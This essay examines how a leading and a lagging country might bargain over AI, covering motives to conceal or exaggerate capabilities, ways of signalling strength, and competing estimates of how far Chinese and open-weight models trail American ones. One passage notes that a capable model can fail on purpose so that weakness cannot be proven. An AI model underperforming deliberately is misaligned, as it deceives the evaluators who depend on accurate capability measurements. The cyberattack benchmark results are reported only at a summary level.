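The threat of attack can also be a reason to look weaker. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that the United States or China would normally go to war over the other's data centres, since both have nuclear weapons. But it considers an attack more likely if one side's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A leader would then have the strongest reason to understate its capabilities just as its lead was becoming decisive.

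A side that hides its capabilities might still be attacked. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, find that peace prevails in their model when military investments are perfectly visible, because the threat of preventive war deters states from making them. If investments can go undetected, a state may be tempted to build up its power in secret and present it as a fait accompli. Its adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a buildup.

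Laboratories also worry about copying. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI relied on capabilities extracted from American models. Keeping the best model private makes copying harder, but it also leaves rivals unsure how good the model is. If the committee is right, Chinese developers' released models would overstate how well they could keep up if they lost access to American ones. Those developers would also have a reason to hide this, because an American negotiator would want to know it.

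A laboratory might play down a breakthrough even to its own government, since officials have a stronger reason to take control of a model that looks strategically vital. But a laboratory that looks unimpressive risks losing government funding. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all received awards from the US government for military uses of AI, with a ceiling of $200 million.

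Rivals may also work faster if they learn that they are behind. OpenAI says it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, then a famous open question about fluid flow, within days of hearing a rumour of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding models how the fear of speeding up rivals affects safety warnings. In the model, a laboratory that has found solid evidence of a danger can publish it or stay silent. Publishing helps others protect themselves, but it also hints that the laboratory is advanced, because advanced projects are more likely to run into such dangers. A rival may then speed up its own research. An advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose, so it stays silent more often.

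Suppose half of the laboratories that discover a danger are advanced. If they publish a warning 10% of the time and the others do so 25% of the time, only 29% of the warnings come from advanced laboratories. Someone who judged the state of the field by its public warnings would be misled, even if the evidence of danger in each one were completely accurate, because the warnings would come disproportionately from laboratories with less to protect.

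Surprise is another reason to mislead an opponent. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager describes states that are determined to fight but act as if they aren't, to catch an opponent unprepared. A leader that never intends to hand over control might likewise sound open to the idea, hoping that the laggard would put less effort into catching up during the talks.

A laboratory may exaggerate to investors in the same month that it hides a model from competitors, and its public statements reach both. Rivals therefore can't correct for the misstatements by discounting every claim, as they could if laboratories only exaggerated. When an American company describes its new model as a modest improvement, a lagging rival has to consider that the description might be accurate, that it might exaggerate a disappointing result for investors, or that it might understate a large advance the company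 wants to hide.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can estimate the capacity of a rival's data centres from satellite images and public sources. According to Delaney, it is much harder to tell from a distance which algorithms a data centre is running or how capable the resulting AI is, and this will get harder as developers keep their most advanced models internal for longer. Public evidence, such as a released model, shows only the minimum that a developer can do.

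Some false claims about capabilities are harder to sustain than others. A laggard would struggle to pretend it had a giant data centre, but it could claim to have found an algorithm that gets twice as much out of its existing chips. Spies inside a rival's project could often expose such a claim, as Delaney notes. But a government may be unable to use their intelligence in a negotiation without giving them away. It might know that the leader is bluffing but have to act as if it only suspected so.

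According to *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), states are reluctant to reveal where they use AI in diplomacy and security, and developers face commercial and contractual pressure not to disclose how their models fail in classified settings. Outsiders may therefore miss both a rival's most important uses of AI and its worst failures.

Government testers can see more than most outsiders, and they sometimes publish what they find. The US government's tester, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of them, and the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

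In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Later that month Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let it resume, in a letter that credited the centre with showing publicly how the leading Chinese models compare with American ones (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*).

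Ro Khanna made a narrower complaint in a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August 2026. Writing for the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), he cited press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. Those results matter a lot for judging whether to trust the models, but they would hardly change anyone's estimate of how decisive the American lead is. CAISI was also still reporting some findings on capabilities. The letter cites a July assessment, carried out with the UK's AI Security Institute, of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

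Khanna also asked the Commerce Secretary to explain reports of a block on publishing model assessments, and this matters more for bargaining. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research by early November. Published comparisons give Beijing an idea of how large Washington thinks the lead is. Without them, American negotiators can more freely quote whichever estimate suits them. National security may well be the reason publication stopped, but Beijing still has to guess at Washington's estimate.

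### Signals that a weak leader could not afford

A laggard has more reason to believe a claim of strength if making it would leave a weak leader worse off. Suppose the leader in the example now names the terms. A laggard will concede 60 if it knows the leader is weak and 100 if it knows the leader is strong. A weak leader therefore gains 40 by being taken for strong, while a strong leader gains only 20 because it can get 80 by walking away.

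Burning money would therefore prove nothing, because a weak leader would pay more than a strong one for the same reputation. An expensive new data centre would also prove nothing if it cost both of them the same. A convincing signal has to cost a strong leader less than 20 and a weak one more than 40.

Asking for a lot and risking refusal can also work, because a failed deal hurts a weak leader more than a strong one. Suppose the laggard rejects two-thirds of all demands for 100. A weak leader that bluffs gets 100 a third of the time and 40 otherwise, for an average of 60. It could have had 60 by asking for it, so it gains nothing by bluffing. A strong leader averages about 87, which is better than walking away with 80. The laggard can now trust a demand for 100, but two-thirds of its negotiations with strong leaders fail. Some risk of failure is unavoidable in Fey and Ramsay's framework,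 where a stronger side can expect more than a weaker one only if the talks might fail.

A strong side can prove its strength without giving up much, as long as a weak side could not stage the same demonstration. During difficult negotiations in 1887, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of Germany's secret treaty with Austria. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) uses this and other cases to show that leaders have often found ways to prove their strength with little sacrifice.

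An AI leader might demonstrate its capabilities by solving a famous mathematical problem with a proof that a computer can check, or by finding security flaws that other people can confirm. Such a result shows that the system has reached at least a certain level. It doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much of the work people did, or whether the same system could speed up AI research. A laggard could accept the result and still doubt that the lead will last.

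Demonstrating an advantage may also use up some of it. Lindsey argues that states often hide their strength because an opponent that knew about it could prepare. If a leader lists the flaws it found in a rival's networks to prove that its AI can break in, the rival will fix them. A leader could instead agree to terms that depend on later results, such as receiving extra votes only if its next model passes an agreed test. A weak leader would find this offer less attractive because it would expect to fail the test. But the leader would have to trust the new body to run the test fairly and hand over the votes after the leader had given up control.

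Weakness is harder to prove than strength. A leader can't calm a frightened laggard by showing that its model fails at a task, because a capable model can fail on purpose and the laggard can't tell whether the leader has a better one that it hasn't shown.

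## How large the lead is and why measurements differ

Outsiders can at least measure the models that companies release. In 2026, estimates of how far the best Chinese or freely downloadable models trailed the best American ones ranged from about two to eight months. Much of the spread comes from differences in method, so two governments could each rely on a respectable test and still disagree about the size of the lead.

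### How a "months behind" figure is made

A figure in months starts with a score for each model. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, gets its scores from a simple version of item response theory, a method from educational testing. From one set of exam results, the method estimates both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability:

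p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) succeeds half the time. The odds of success (the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing) are e^(θ − δ), so a more capable model's odds are higher than a weaker model's by the same factor on every task. CAISI fits θ and δ to the results. In May 2026 it did this for 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

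On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times the odds (3^(460/200)). If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance, and if DeepSeek's chance is 10%, GPT-5.5's should be about 58%.

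Average scores understate the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4. On CAISI's hacking benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the tasks and DeepSeek V4 solved 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were only about five times as high. The average includes tasks that both models solve easily and tasks that neither can solve, which hides some of the difference on the tasks in between.

CAISI converts points into months by plotting the scores of each country's best released models against their release dates and fitting a trend line. American models reached DeepSeek V4's level about eight months before it came out, when OpenAI released GPT-5. If GPT-5 would also score about 800, the American frontier rose by about 54 points a month over those eight months. CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek V4 is plus or minus 28 points, or only about half a month of progress at that rate.

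How much capability a month of lead represents depends on how fast models improve. If American models had improved twice as fast, the same 460-point gap would have counted as a lag of about four months. The eight-month figure is the age of the American model that DeepSeek V4 matches, and the next Chinese model might need more or less time than that to match GPT-5.5.

### One model, two lags

DeepSeek's own results suggest a much smaller lag. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's results for V4 show why its estimate of the lag is six months longer.

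| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Scientific reasoning | 79% | 72% | 74% |
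| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points on the first three benchmarks, none of which DeepSeek reported. It does better than Opus 4.6 on four of the last six, so someone who saw only those six rows would conclude that it had caught up.

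DeepSeek may have trained its model on public benchmark questions, or on a lot of similar material. That would not have helped much with PortBench or the ARC-AGI-2 set, because the testers keep those tasks private. But the public mathematics tests are also nearly too easy for all three models, and a model can't show much of a lead when its rivals already score 95%. The private tests also demand different skills. CAISI's results can't separate these explanations, but a set of new, unpublished mathematics problems that all three models found hard would help.

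CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which would have prevented it from picking those on which DeepSeek did badly, but it still had to decide how much each should count. It gave five domains equal weight, so the single hacking benchmark counts as much as all three mathematics benchmarks together. Going by the nine benchmarks in the table, the three on which DeepSeek V4 does worst carry half the total weight. Someone who gave mathematics more weight could defend a much shorter estimate of the lag.

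Negotiators could use either figure. Suppose, for illustration, that each month of lead adds 0.04 to decisiveness. If the leader believes the lag is eight months and the laggard believes it is two, their estimates of decisiveness differ by 0.24. With costs of 10 each, a deal is possible only if they differ by no more than 0.20.

### Estimates from capability indexes

Other groups also combine many benchmarks into one score but use different rules to decide when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average.

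The result depends on what counts as "significantly better". Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months. The choice of threshold matters because the scores are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, but its plausible range of about 148 to 159 includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.

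Epoch AI used the same index to compare the two countries and found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was longest in early 2024, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model overtook it until May 2024.

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the two comparisons involve many of the same models. But they cover different periods and treat ties differently: the country comparison counted two models as equal if they were within one point. American open-weight models count as catching up in the open-versus-closed comparison and as part of the lead in the country comparison. The country comparison is more relevant to a bargain between Washington and Beijing, but it is older.

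### Estimates from hacking tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that did about as well on the same tests. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), open-weight models were four to seven months behind in July 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The best of them was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

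AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The results also don't show whether a model that gets stuck halfway lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found two lags for this model. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is about four months older, but its overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which is about six months older. DeepSeek V4 had been weak at hacking compared with mathematics, so Chinese models don't all lag in the same areas.

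Opinion swung sharply that month when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said America's "commanding lead" was gone. It relied mainly on rankings from Arena, a site where people vote for the model's answer they prefer. Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking and cost 40% less.

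*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the release, reported very different results. The two institutes tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven.

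These results show that Arena's rankings were poor evidence that the whole lead had disappeared. Axios may still have been right about websites, since a model can be excellent at one kind of work and mediocre at another. The hacking results are also limited, because the institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. They also measured the American models' full ability by turning off safeguards that limit how much hacking help ordinary customers get.

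Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Five months later, in September, Anthropic researchers compared it with Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). However, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index and Mythos Preview scored 165 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a laggard can acquire the same dangerous ability as the leader and still be worse at using it.

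Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the index put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, and GPT-5.5, from April, scored 162. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

The most recent estimates concern Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. On 3 December, this method put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. The original Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, in three simulated attacks. Since Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October,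 this implies a lag of about four months in hacking.

| Date in 2026 | Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | About 2 months |
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's benchmarks | About 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 months, or 6 with a stricter rule |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
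| July | AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October | Barry | Open-weight and closed models, hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 93 days |
| December | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, simulated attacks | About 4 months |

The rows measure different things, so the last column doesn't show that the gap first grew and then shrank. Only a series that uses one method throughout, such as AISI's comparison of its own results from 2025 and 2026, can show a trend.

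### Dates, effort and cost

Even with an agreed score, the lag depends on the dates used to measure it. Raschka counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published its weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because another 29 days had passed. But customers could already use the model in October, and counting from that release, it was one to two months behind Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched.

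The leader's release date matters just as much. If Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 a month later, and no other public model had reached the same score in the meantime, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have looked a month closer, even though Anthropic's actual capabilities would have been the same.

Testers can also get very different results from the same model depending on how much computation they let it use. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by Lyptus Research, which measured the hacking tasks models can handle by how long those tasks take people. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about 3.1 hours with two million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and about 10.5 hours with ten million.

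Lyptus also found that this length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress, while open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind. A tester who gave the larger budget to one side could therefore create a lead or erase one. CAISI controls the budgets in its comparisons for this reason. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal effort, though. AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it did not try to adapt its setup to get the best out of them.

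Cost raises a different problem, because a cheaper model can make more attempts for the same money. At list prices, a full run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. If a model succeeds one time in ten, seven independent attempts give it a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Extra attempts don't help with a task the model can never do, but for other tasks, an attacker who needs only one success might reasonably think a cheap model from last year is as good as an expensive new one.

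The saving also depends on which American model DeepSeek V4 is compared with. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, a small model of similar capability, and found that DeepSeek V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the benchmark. A laggard could correctly say that its model was far cheaper than the best American ones, but the leader could reply that it had a cheap model too.

### Why released models don't bound the real gap

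All of these estimates leave out at least some of what the developers have in private. Suppose the best released models are g months apart. The leader's best private model is a months ahead of its best released one, and the laggard's is b months ahead of its own. Measured in months of the leader's progress, the real gap is then:

g + a − b

The real lead can be larger or smaller than the gap between released models, because the leader and the laggard may be holding back different amounts of progress. For example, if the gap between released models is three months, and the leader is holding back four months of progress while the laggard is holding back one, the real lead is six months. If the leader is instead holding back one month and the laggard four, they are level.

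Comparisons of publicly released models can understate the American lead. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. CAISI's comparison of 1 May covered only publicly released models, so it left out Mythos Preview. According to AISI, that model had made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing in 2023.

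Epoch AI and Raschka both acknowledge the problem. Epoch AI thinks its four-month estimate may be too low, partly because the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models. This is plausible, but it assumes that Chinese developers hold back less. Their practice of publishing weights is some evidence for this, but a developer can publish one model and keep a better one.

The leader and the laggard each know the full capabilities of only their own AI, so even if they agreed on a perfect test for measuring the lead, each would still have to guess what the other was hiding.

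### What more data would settle

More testing would remove some of the disagreement. Testing DeepSeek V4 on new private questions would show how much of its success in mathematics came from familiarity with public tests. Running Kimi K3 on more hacking benchmarks would reduce uncertainty about its overall score. Testing every model at several budgets would show whether a lead survives when both sides spend more. If developers allowed access to their unreleased models, evaluators could measure a and b instead of guessing.

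Other differences come from choices about what should count as a lead. No test can determine whether mathematics should count as much as hacking, whether a near-tie means that the laggard has caught up, or whether price matters. These choices can easily move the result by several months, and the two sides disagree about them openly, since each has an obvious reason to prefer the ones that suit it.

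The best measure to use depends on how a lead might become decisive. Hacking tests matter most if the danger is that the leader could break into its rival's networks. If the danger is that AI will speed up AI research, none of these estimates measures the lead directly. Software engineering tests come closest, and DeepSeek V4 was seven percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on one of CAISI's software engineering benchmarks and 34 behind on the other. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a seven-month lag in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture, which is a useful test of visual reasoning but probably has little bearing on national security.

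Some people prefer to measure the lead by the computing power available for AI rather than by the performance of released models. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72% of the world's AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Comparing released models would not reveal this advantage of about seven to one. An American negotiator could accept that Chinese models are only three months behind and still argue that the lead is large, because the United States has far more chips for building the next ones. A Chinese negotiator could reply that Chinese developers have stayed within a few months of the frontier with far fewer chips.

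## How fast a lead compounds

Whether a lead becomes decisive depends more on how fast it grows than on how large it is now. If the gap changes at a constant rate λ a year, after t years it is e^(λt) times its present size. Over five years, a six-month lead would grow to about ten months (1.65 times its initial size) at λ = +0.1 and shrink to less than three months (0.47 times) at λ = −0.15.

Small differences in λ soon outweigh large differences in the starting point. Estimates of DeepSeek V4's lag ranged from two months to eight, but a two-month gap growing at λ = 0.28 a year reaches eight months after five years. If a lead had to reach two years to be decisive, a leader six months ahead would get there in under three years at λ = 0.5, in about 14 years at λ = 0.1, and never if λ were zero or negative.

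### A model of a lead that feeds itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the RAND think tank, models a leader and a laggard whose AI can do any job a human can. The model includes three gaps between them, which are T, in how good their AI is; D, in how widely they use it; and H, in the hardware they have to run it on. Each gap is on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means the two are level, 0.5 means the leader is 65% ahead, and 2 means the leader is at about seven times the laggard's level.

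The leader begins with a head start in all three, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, the gaps change according to three equations, in which Y is the gap in income:

dT/dt = λT·T + β·min(D, H)

dD/dt = λD·D + ρ·T − τ·max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = λH·H + μ·Y

Each λ is the rate at which a gap would grow or shrink if nothing else affected it. It is negative if the laggard catches up by copying and investing, and at −0.14 the gap halves in about five years. The other terms let one gap affect another. A high β means the leader's AI improves a lot from wider use, although the leader learns only from AI it has the chips to run. A high ρ means better AI soon leads to wider use. If the gap in use outgrows the gap in hardware, τ pulls it back. μ measures how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware.

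In Sytsma's model, income depends on technology, its use, and ordinary capital such as factories. Investment adjusts at once in one version and over years in another. Slow investment mainly delays the leader's gains.

In this model, a lead can keep growing in three ways. The simplest is a positive λT, which means better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the laggard can copy it. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion, and at the values used in the simulations, nothing else in the model can stop it.

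A lead can also grow through use, even if the laggard is good at copying, because wider use improves the leader's AI and better AI leads to wider use. The technology gap T and the gap in use D hold steady if each gains from the other exactly what it loses to catching up, so that βD = −λT·T and ρT = −λD·D. Multiplying these gives βρ = λT·λD, and if βρ is any larger, the lead grows. Suppose the technology gap would shrink by itself at 0.15 a year and the gap in use at 0.20. The product of these rates is 0.03, so the lead grows if β and ρ are each 0.2, which gives a product of 0.04. But the gaps would then grow by less than 3% a year and take about 26 years to double, so a lead can keep growing and still hardly matter to anyone now in office.

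The last way a lead can compound is through hardware. When chips are scarce, a richer leader can buy more of them, run more AI, learn more from it and grow richer still. With fast investment, this loop can sustain a lead if βμ > λT(λH + μ). Suppose the technology gap shrinks at 0.15 a year and the hardware gap at 0.20. If μ is 0.1, which Sytsma compares to wartime mobilisation, β has to exceed only 0.15. If μ is 0.003, which reflects spending on cloud computing in late 2025, β would have to be almost 10. Sytsma's range for β only goes up to 1, so the hardware loop can't sustain a lead at that level of spending.

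Spending is rising, however. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power. Part of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's larger share of the total, since its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. These figures mostly reflect two American companies, so they are weak evidence about how quickly the United States is pulling away from China.

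### What the simulations assume

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The lead faded in 20% to 24% of runs, whether the head start lasted 3 months or 24. In the other runs, a longer head start made the outcome more extreme. With fast investment, the leader's income reached 100 times the laggard's within 20 years in 46% of runs after a 3-month head start and in 62% after a 24-month one. Of all the runs that reached this gap, 96% had a positive λT. Only 80 of them relied on the hardware loop, and two on wider use alone.

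In the model, the length of the head start hardly affects whether a lead fades. This follows almost directly from the equations, which are linear apart from the limit set by hardware, so doubling every gap doubles how fast it grows or shrinks but can't reverse its direction. Sytsma acknowledges that in reality a laggard might catch up faster when it has more to copy, and that a lead might then level off at some very large size instead of growing forever.

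The high share of extreme outcomes depends on which values of λT went in. Sytsma drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws were positive by assumption. That is about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, and 78% of them produced a hundredfold income gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, about 5% did, and in 56% the lead faded. Someone could accept every equation and still expect a very different future by giving a positive λT more or less weight:

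| Probability that λT is positive | Lead fades | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 13% |
| 25% | 42% | 24% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 21% | 51% |
| 90% | 6% | 70% |

In the runs in neither column, the lead keeps widening without becoming extreme. On average, the leader's income in these runs was only about 30% higher than the laggard's after 20 years. Sytsma counts these leads as a "decisive economic advantage", but few governments would hand over much to a rival because it might be 30% richer in the 2040s. Sytsma also says that even an extreme economic lead need not allow one side to coerce the other.

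The cause of a growing lead affects how long a laggard can safely wait. Sytsma simulated a laggard that does nothing until the leader's income is five times its own, and then tries to restrict the leader's chips, hardware investment and research. Moderate restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in only 6% of cases with a positive λT, but in 68% of the others. A laggard that expects an intelligence explosion therefore has good reason to settle early, while a leader that expects one has reason to stall, since its walk-away value should rise every year.

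### A guess about what rivals can copy

Sytsma derives the upper limit for λT from work by Eth and Davidson on what would happen if AI took over AI research. By their estimate, recent improvements in AI software have been worth a doubling of computing power about every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale. Automating research would speed this up by a factor m of three to six. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap, and that the leader keeps a share θ of the speed-up after rivals have copied the rest. This gives:

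λT ≈ θ × 0.5 × (m − 1) × 1.4

With θ at 0.25 and m at 4, the result is 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. There is some evidence for counting half of software progress, because past studies credit better algorithms with 40% to 60% of AI's improvement. The value of θ is a guess, and changing it has a large effect:

| Share of the speed-up the leader keeps (θ) | Research 1.3 times as fast | Twice as fast | Four times as fast |
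|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 75% | 0.16 | 0.53 | 1.58 |

A leader gains as much on its rival by doubling its research speed and keeping three-quarters of the benefit as by quadrupling its speed and keeping a quarter. The share a leader keeps depends on how much rivals learn from stolen secrets, published papers, staff who change employers, and querying the leader's models. A leader can influence this share by keeping its methods secret, though it can't be sure how well that is working.

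The upper limit has a second problem. The formula gives the amount by which the gap rises each year, but the model treats the result as a rate that multiplies the gap. A leader who is 65% ahead has a T of 0.5. If T rises by 0.5 every year, it reaches 3 after five years and the leader is about 20 times ahead. If T instead grows in proportion to its own size at a rate of 0.5, it reaches 6.1 over the same period and the leader is about 440 times ahead. Proportional growth would make sense if a larger lead brought a larger speed-up, but a fixed speed-up doesn't imply that. The simulations with a high λT therefore probably exaggerate how fast a lead would grow.

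### Explosion, slow dominance or catching up

The argument for an intelligence explosion is that each model helps build a better one, while success attracts money for more hardware. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

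Rapid progress doesn't necessarily widen a lead. A laggard six months behind might make the same progress six months later. But for those six months the leader would have much better AI than anyone else, and might use that time to make catching up impossible. Davidson has also argued that a country could gain dominance just by growing faster than everyone else until its economy was far larger than theirs.

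According to Sytsma, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive advantage could arise even if progress were gradual. One way is for a lead of constant length to become more valuable as research speeds up. If both sides start improving their AI three times as fast, a six-month lead would still measure six months, but it would contain as much progress as 18 months did before.

People who expect leads to erode can point to other technologies, which rivals have usually managed to imitate. Economists commonly assume that about 15% of research knowledge becomes obsolete each year, and Sytsma builds on that figure to set a range for how fast a laggard catches up. At 15% a year, a technology gap would halve in under five years. Recent experience with AI also gives them some support. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones for years, and the UK's AI Security Institute found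 that open-weight models' lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and July 2026. This is the best evidence that leads erode, but it comes mostly from a period when AI did much less of the research.

Others doubt that even a large lead would bring dominance. The most prominent is Fearon, whose theory of war is the source of the bargaining range. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* summarises his recent work as arguing that a nuclear power could protect its weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome. Brilliant designs would also have to be procured and produced before they changed the military balance. Some analysts also think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Fearon's argument is stronger than the espionage argument, because a laggard with secure nuclear weapons doesn't need to catch up. Those weapons wouldn't protect it from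 economic decline, though.

Delaney thinks that if only one country developed superintelligence, it would be more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It might outgrow the rest of the world, invent new weapons, or undermine its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A reader who had also looked into the question put the chance below 10%, arguing that almost none of the military abilities people imagine would reliably disable a nuclear deterrent, that becoming much better than the best human hackers would be very hard, and that there are possible defences against drone swarms.

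A difference this large would block a deal. Suppose both sides give the leader an 80% chance of reaching superintelligence alone, and see no other way for it to become dominant. A leader who shares Delaney's view puts decisiveness at 0.40 or more, and a laggard who agrees with the reader puts it at 0.08 or less. They differ by at least 0.32, but with costs of 10 each, a deal is possible only if they differ by no more than 0.20.

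### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Nobody can yet test what Delaney and the reader disagree about, but research is already speeding up. From August to October 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic to measure the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

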